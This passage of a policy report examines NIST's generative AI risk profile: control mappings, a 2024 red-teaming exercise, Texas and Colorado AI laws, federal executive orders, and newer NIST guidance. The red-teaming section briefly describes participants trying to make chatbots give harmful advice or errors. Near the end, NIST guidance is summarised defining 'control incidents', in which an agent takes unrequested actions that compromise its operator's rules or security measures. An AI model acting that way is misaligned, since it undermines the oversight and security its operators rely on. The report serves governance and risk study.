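Companies often manage compliance through controls, which are specific measures they can assign to someone and later check. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) matches the profile's actions to a general catalogue of controls. Each match has a type, such as "intersects with" or "subset of", and a strength of up to 10.

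Of the first 32 actions, 28 have at least one matching control. The other four concern risk tiers, the contents of an AI inventory, the retirement of systems, and changes to roles within an organisation. In all four, organisations are supposed to "consider" a list of factors. It would be hard to check whether an organisation has done so, so it makes sense that these actions have no matching control.

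The matches lose a lot of detail. GV-1.3-002, the minimum thresholds for release, intersects with two controls on performance measures, with a strength of 5 for each. But these controls are about the performance of the company's security and compliance programme. The hospital could satisfy them by tracking how quickly it installs software updates, without setting an error limit for its summaries. GV-1.3-003, the plan to test highly capable models for CBRN and cyberattack capabilities, is a subset of a general control on AI testing. A developer could meet that control without running those tests.

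The Secure Controls Framework helps a company find where the profile overlaps with work it already does. However, completing a set of controls does not prove that the company has carried out the profile's suggested actions.

In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), Eticas, which audits AI systems, checked whether its own list of risks was complete by comparing it with the twelve in NIST's profile. Eticas chose the profile because it was authoritative and had a fixed number of risks. Its list covered seven of them directly and four partially, but did not cover intellectual property. A system audit can test whether a model leaks confidential information, but can't settle questions of copyright or patents. The comparison tested only Eticas's list, so it doesn't show whether NIST's list is complete or whether the suggested actions are sufficient.

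To check the actions, one would start from known harms and look for actions that address them. Impersonation is a useful case because it was behind many of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied. It appears by name in only one action, MS-2.6-006, which is to verify that systems properly handle requests for help with impersonation, cyberattacks and weapons, among other things. That action is tagged CBRN and Information Security. Another action covers deepfakes, but mostly as a problem of content provenance. A bank worried about a fake video call from its chief executive would find little about protecting itself.

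### The October 2024 red-teaming exercise

There is little evidence of how well guidance like this works in practice. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) concludes that methods for assessing AI risk are often theoretical or tied to one field, and often haven't been tested thoroughly across different organisations.

On 24–26 October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and an unnamed US government partner ran an exercise to test the profile during a conference on machine learning and information security. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes its two aims as finding vulnerabilities in the participating AI systems and assessing how useful the profile was as a framework for evaluating risks and suggested mitigations.

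The organisers recruited from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online contest with 457 participants. Those participants had tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. *Red Teaming 2*, a participant's blog post, places the October event in Arlington, Virginia, and describes people working together to exploit chatbots, a document-search system and a generator of video avatars.

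Four companies or other system owners submitted office software that used generative AI. The participants worked in two teams. They first tried to make the systems produce harmful outputs or behaviour in six risk categories, then judged how useful the categories had been for red-teaming each system. The second task is relevant here because a category can sound clear in a document even when people disagree about whether a particular output belongs in it.

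Kennedy and colleagues describe this design in their paper but don't report what the teams thought of the categories. One reason they give for holding the exercise is that popular lists of risks are often too general to use without adapting them to the norms and values of the place where a system will operate. Reva Schwartz, one of the paper's authors, was also among the NIST staff and guest researchers who worked on the profile.

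Even a clear verdict would have covered only part of the profile. The teams used six categories, while NIST lists twelve, and the participants were there for their skill at breaking AI systems. They were well placed to judge whether "Information Security" or "Data Privacy" was a workable target for an attack. A hospital's doctors and managers would need months of use to judge whether they could use the actions to run a record-summarising tool safely.

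## Who relies on the profile, and what is its standing now?

The profile is voluntary, but in Texas a company that follows it may find it easier to defend itself in court.

### The defence in Texas law

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) prohibits certain uses of AI. For example, a company may not develop or deploy a system with the intent to encourage suicide or unlawfully discriminate against a protected group. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the state code published by the Texas Legislature.

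The state's attorney general enforces the act, and individuals can't sue under it. Before going to court, the attorney general must send the company a written notice of the alleged violation. The attorney general can't sue if, within 60 days, the company fixes the problem, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it couldn't, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

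Even in court, a company isn't liable for a violation that it discovered in certain ways, such as through testing, through feedback from other people or by following state agencies' guidelines. It can also point to an internal review, but only if it follows a recognised framework. To use the profile in this defence, the company must show that:

1. it discovered the violation,
2. it did so through an internal review process, and
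3. it "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the profile.

For the last step, the company can use another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk instead of the profile. The legislature didn't name the AI RMF separately, but that framework would probably qualify. It would also suit some companies better, because HB 149 applies to all kinds of AI, while the profile covers only generative AI.

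Following the profile is therefore not a defence in itself. *Texas 89th Legislature*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker, omits the internal review, suggesting that substantial compliance is enough. A company that relied on this summary could still be liable for a violation that its reviewers had missed.

Most of the act's prohibitions for private companies depend on intent, so a company that breaks one will usually know before an internal review finds it. The defence is more useful for duties that don't depend on intent. Health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in connection with their treatment, normally by the date the treatment starts. The profile only advises organisations to consider such disclosure, so a hospital could follow the profile and still break this rule. If an internal review found that one ward had used a record-summarising tool for months without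 telling patients, the hospital could use the defence.

An organisation relying on the profile would have to persuade a court that it had substantially complied, and the legislature didn't define substantial compliance. NIST lets each organisation choose among the 212 suggested actions. A hospital might carry out 60 of them and have good reasons for skipping the rest, and it would be wise to write those reasons down at the time.

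The profile could also help before a case reaches court. When the attorney general investigates a consumer's complaint, the company may have to supply its performance metrics, the system's known limitations and a description of how it monitors the system after release. A company that has worked through the Measure and Manage actions should already have most of this.

### Colorado's change of approach

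Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, referred to the AI RMF but not to the profile. Companies that used AI for consequential decisions about people had to take reasonable care. They could show this by running a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The act also included a defence based on recognised frameworks, and the attorney general could add other frameworks. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, notes that the company had to prove that it met the conditions for this defence.

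Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The repeal takes effect on the same date, so the 2024 act formally remains law until then.

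The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets specific duties and does not refer to NIST or any risk management framework. Developers must tell their customers what a system is for, where it shouldn't be used and what categories of personal data went into its training, as far as they know. When an automated system contributes to a decision against someone, such as the refusal of a loan, the company must explain the decision within 30 days and offer a human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, and must consider the relevant evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. NIST left these details open when it suggested human moderation "where appropriate".

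Colorado's new approach gives companies less freedom, but it is easier to tell whether they have complied. The Texas approach saves legislators from writing their own technical rules. However, it makes part of a state law depend on a document that a federal agency can rewrite.

### Regulators, auditors and suppliers

A reference in a statute doesn't show that anyone has changed how they build or use AI, and neither does regulators' guidance that resembles the profile.

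The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the US, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. The framework has 16 components, including human oversight, suppliers, testing and monitoring, and it gives an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. Much of this overlaps with the profile, but these are ordinary subjects in bank supervision, so the overlap doesn't show that the OCC drew on the profile. A bank with limited time would do better to start with the OCC's framework, because its examiners will use it.

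Other organisations have used the profile directly. The Secure Controls Framework and Eticas have mapped it to their own lists, which suggests that they expect people to ask about it but doesn't show that any company follows it. Barrett and colleagues went further by including some of its actions in their guide for developers of large models, but the guide doesn't show that developers follow those actions. The October 2024 red-teaming exercise comes closest to showing the profile in practice because it involved real office software, but the trial was too short to show much about routine use.

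NIST also links to examples of organisations using the AI RMF. These examples are for the general framework, which an organisation can use without adopting any of the profile's actions. Organisations that are proud of their work are also more likely to have it featured.

If a hospital postponed a tool because it missed the error threshold set under GV-1.3-002, for example, that would be a real change in practice. An AI developer's statement that it "aligns with" the profile would be much weaker evidence, since developers can choose which actions apply to them. A customer could learn more by asking which actions the developer rejected and whether any it adopted had ever delayed a release.

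Federal purchasing rules can affect suppliers more directly. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to prevent the government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order could be hard to reconcile with the profile. For example, a supplier might respond to the profile's section on bias by adjusting an image generator to show women more often when asked for a judge, and a federal buyer might see that as a social agenda. Because the profile is voluntary, a supplier that wanted the contract would probably put the order first.

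### Why the profile survived the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy. The profile was an obvious candidate for that review, but NIST continued to publish it.

The revocation had no automatic effect on the profile. Biden's order had told NIST to write the document, and NIST had finished it six months earlier. The profile imposes no duties, so it didn't need the order's authority to remain in use. NIST also had a separate legal basis for this kind of work, because Congress had passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which directed it to develop the AI RMF, as NIST explains in *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The administration could still have told NIST to withdraw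 the profile, but that would have been a new decision.

NIST now says less about the profile's origins. In January 2025, its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) described the profile as "developed in part to fulfill" Biden's order. NIST had removed this phrase from the page by June 2026, but in December 2025 its publication record for the profile still cited the revoked order.

### The instruction to revise the AI RMF

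The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to NIST, the plan tasked the agency with revising the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The instruction is about the AI RMF, but it also relates to three of the profile's twelve risks: Information Integrity, Harmful Bias or Homogenization, and Environmental Impacts. These three account for 134 of the 430 risk tags on the suggested actions. The headings of the profile's action tables are outcomes taken from the AI RMF, so if NIST reworded or deleted some of those outcomes, the matching tables would refer to text that no longer existed.

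The main argument for the instruction is that it protects free speech. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, and a government agency that advises companies to reduce it may lead them to suppress lawful opinions. The advice is voluntary, but this only partly answers the concern, because a state can attach legal benefits to following it, as Texas has done. Removing politically divisive subjects might also help the framework last by making it more acceptable to companies and future administrations.

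The main argument against removing the words is that the risks remain. A fake picture of an explosion can still move the stock market. A diagnostic tool that makes more mistakes with one ethnic group is a worse tool, whatever one thinks of diversity programmes, and discrimination law still applies to the company that uses it. Data centres will still use electricity and water. An organisation that relied on the revised framework might fail to check for these problems because the framework no longer mentions them.

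The free-speech argument is strongest for misinformation, because somebody has to decide what is false. It is weaker for bias and environmental impact, where an organisation can often measure error rates or energy use without judging anyone's opinions. Even under Information Integrity, much of the profile's advice is about content provenance. A cryptographic signature can help show that a video came from a particular campaign without anyone deciding whether the campaign's claims are true. NIST could therefore remove the references to misinformation and keep most of the 36 actions that mention provenance.

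How much NIST would change depends on how literally it reads the instruction. In August 2026 it was still publishing the AI RMF's original executive summary, including its passages on inequitable outcomes and sustainability. The summary doesn't contain the words "misinformation", "diversity" or "climate change", so a literal reading would leave it unchanged, while a broader one would require NIST to rewrite several paragraphs.

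### Has NIST revised or withdrawn the profile?

The July 2024 text of the profile appears to be the current one. In June 2026 NIST still listed it among its publications, with no notice that it had been revised, replaced or withdrawn. NIST's November 2026 bulletins on AI incidents and on attacks against AI systems announced other documents, but no new edition of the profile. NIST is also revising the AI RMF itself, and in August 2026 it described that revision as "in progress".

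NIST has also continued to write profiles. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will recommend risk management practices to infrastructure operators.

A new edition of the generative AI profile would matter most in Texas. The defence in state law refers to the profile's "most recent version", so companies would have to compare their practices with the new text even though the legislature had not voted on it. The clause has no transition period. If NIST removed the actions on bias, a company could drop its bias tests and still claim substantial compliance, although the state's ban on intentional discrimination would remain.

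### What the "super intelligence" order changes

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, an executive order directing federal agencies to use the terms "super intelligence" and "SI" for AI in their websites, reports, policy documents and other official communications.

The order applies to future documents. It doesn't alter existing statutes, regulations, contracts or technical documents, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The profile therefore keeps its title and wording. The new term covers the same technology as “AI” did, because the order includes the existing legal definition of AI. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), so the deadline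 was 28 November.

NIST states on its *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page that it is updating its communications to include the term superintelligence (SI). It now applies the term even to the laboratory's research from the past 40 years. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that other agencies have been slower, and some were still writing "AI" in early December.

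For people who use the profile, the change is mainly a nuisance. They may have to search for both terms to find NIST's latest guidance on AI. They may also misjudge a new document's subject, since "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while NIST's documents cover systems that companies already use. Wiley warns that federal terminology could diverge from that of state laws, international standards and companies' own policies. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey sees a similar problem for organisations' governance programmes, though legal definitions remain the same for now.

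The new name could raise a small question in Texas, where the defence cites the profile by its full title. If NIST replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the title of a new edition, a defendant might have to argue that it was still the "most recent version" of the same document, though a court would probably agree.

### Newer guidance from NIST

NIST has begun to fill several of the profile's gaps in separate documents. The most important gap is AI agents, which the profile mentions only once. On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin 2026), by five authors from NIST and outside organisations. According to NIST (2026), this edition focuses on attacks on agents. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and describes ways to limit the damage. Comments are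 open until 18 December.

An agent can also cause harm when nobody attacks it. In October, NIST and two federal security agencies published ten voluntary practices for such cases in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA 2026). *Key Practices* defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. Loss of control is not among the profile's twelve risks, and this document comes much closer to addressing it than the profile's advice on being able to switch a system off. The practices include checking that the monitoring itself works and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, so they are less useful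 to a hospital that licenses a chatbot.

Incident disclosure was one of the profile's four themes, but NIST left it unclear how developers and their customers should share the work. More than 400 people discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. NIST's summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. NIST also plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources for model developers. For now, a hospital and its supplier have to settle in their contract who investigates an incorrect AI-generated summary and who reports it.

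NIST is also working on better tests. It sought comments until 6 October on TEVV-Athlon, a framework for evaluating AI systems, and its November draft on uplift is still open for comment. Both could eventually give organisations firmer methods for the testing that the profile recommends.
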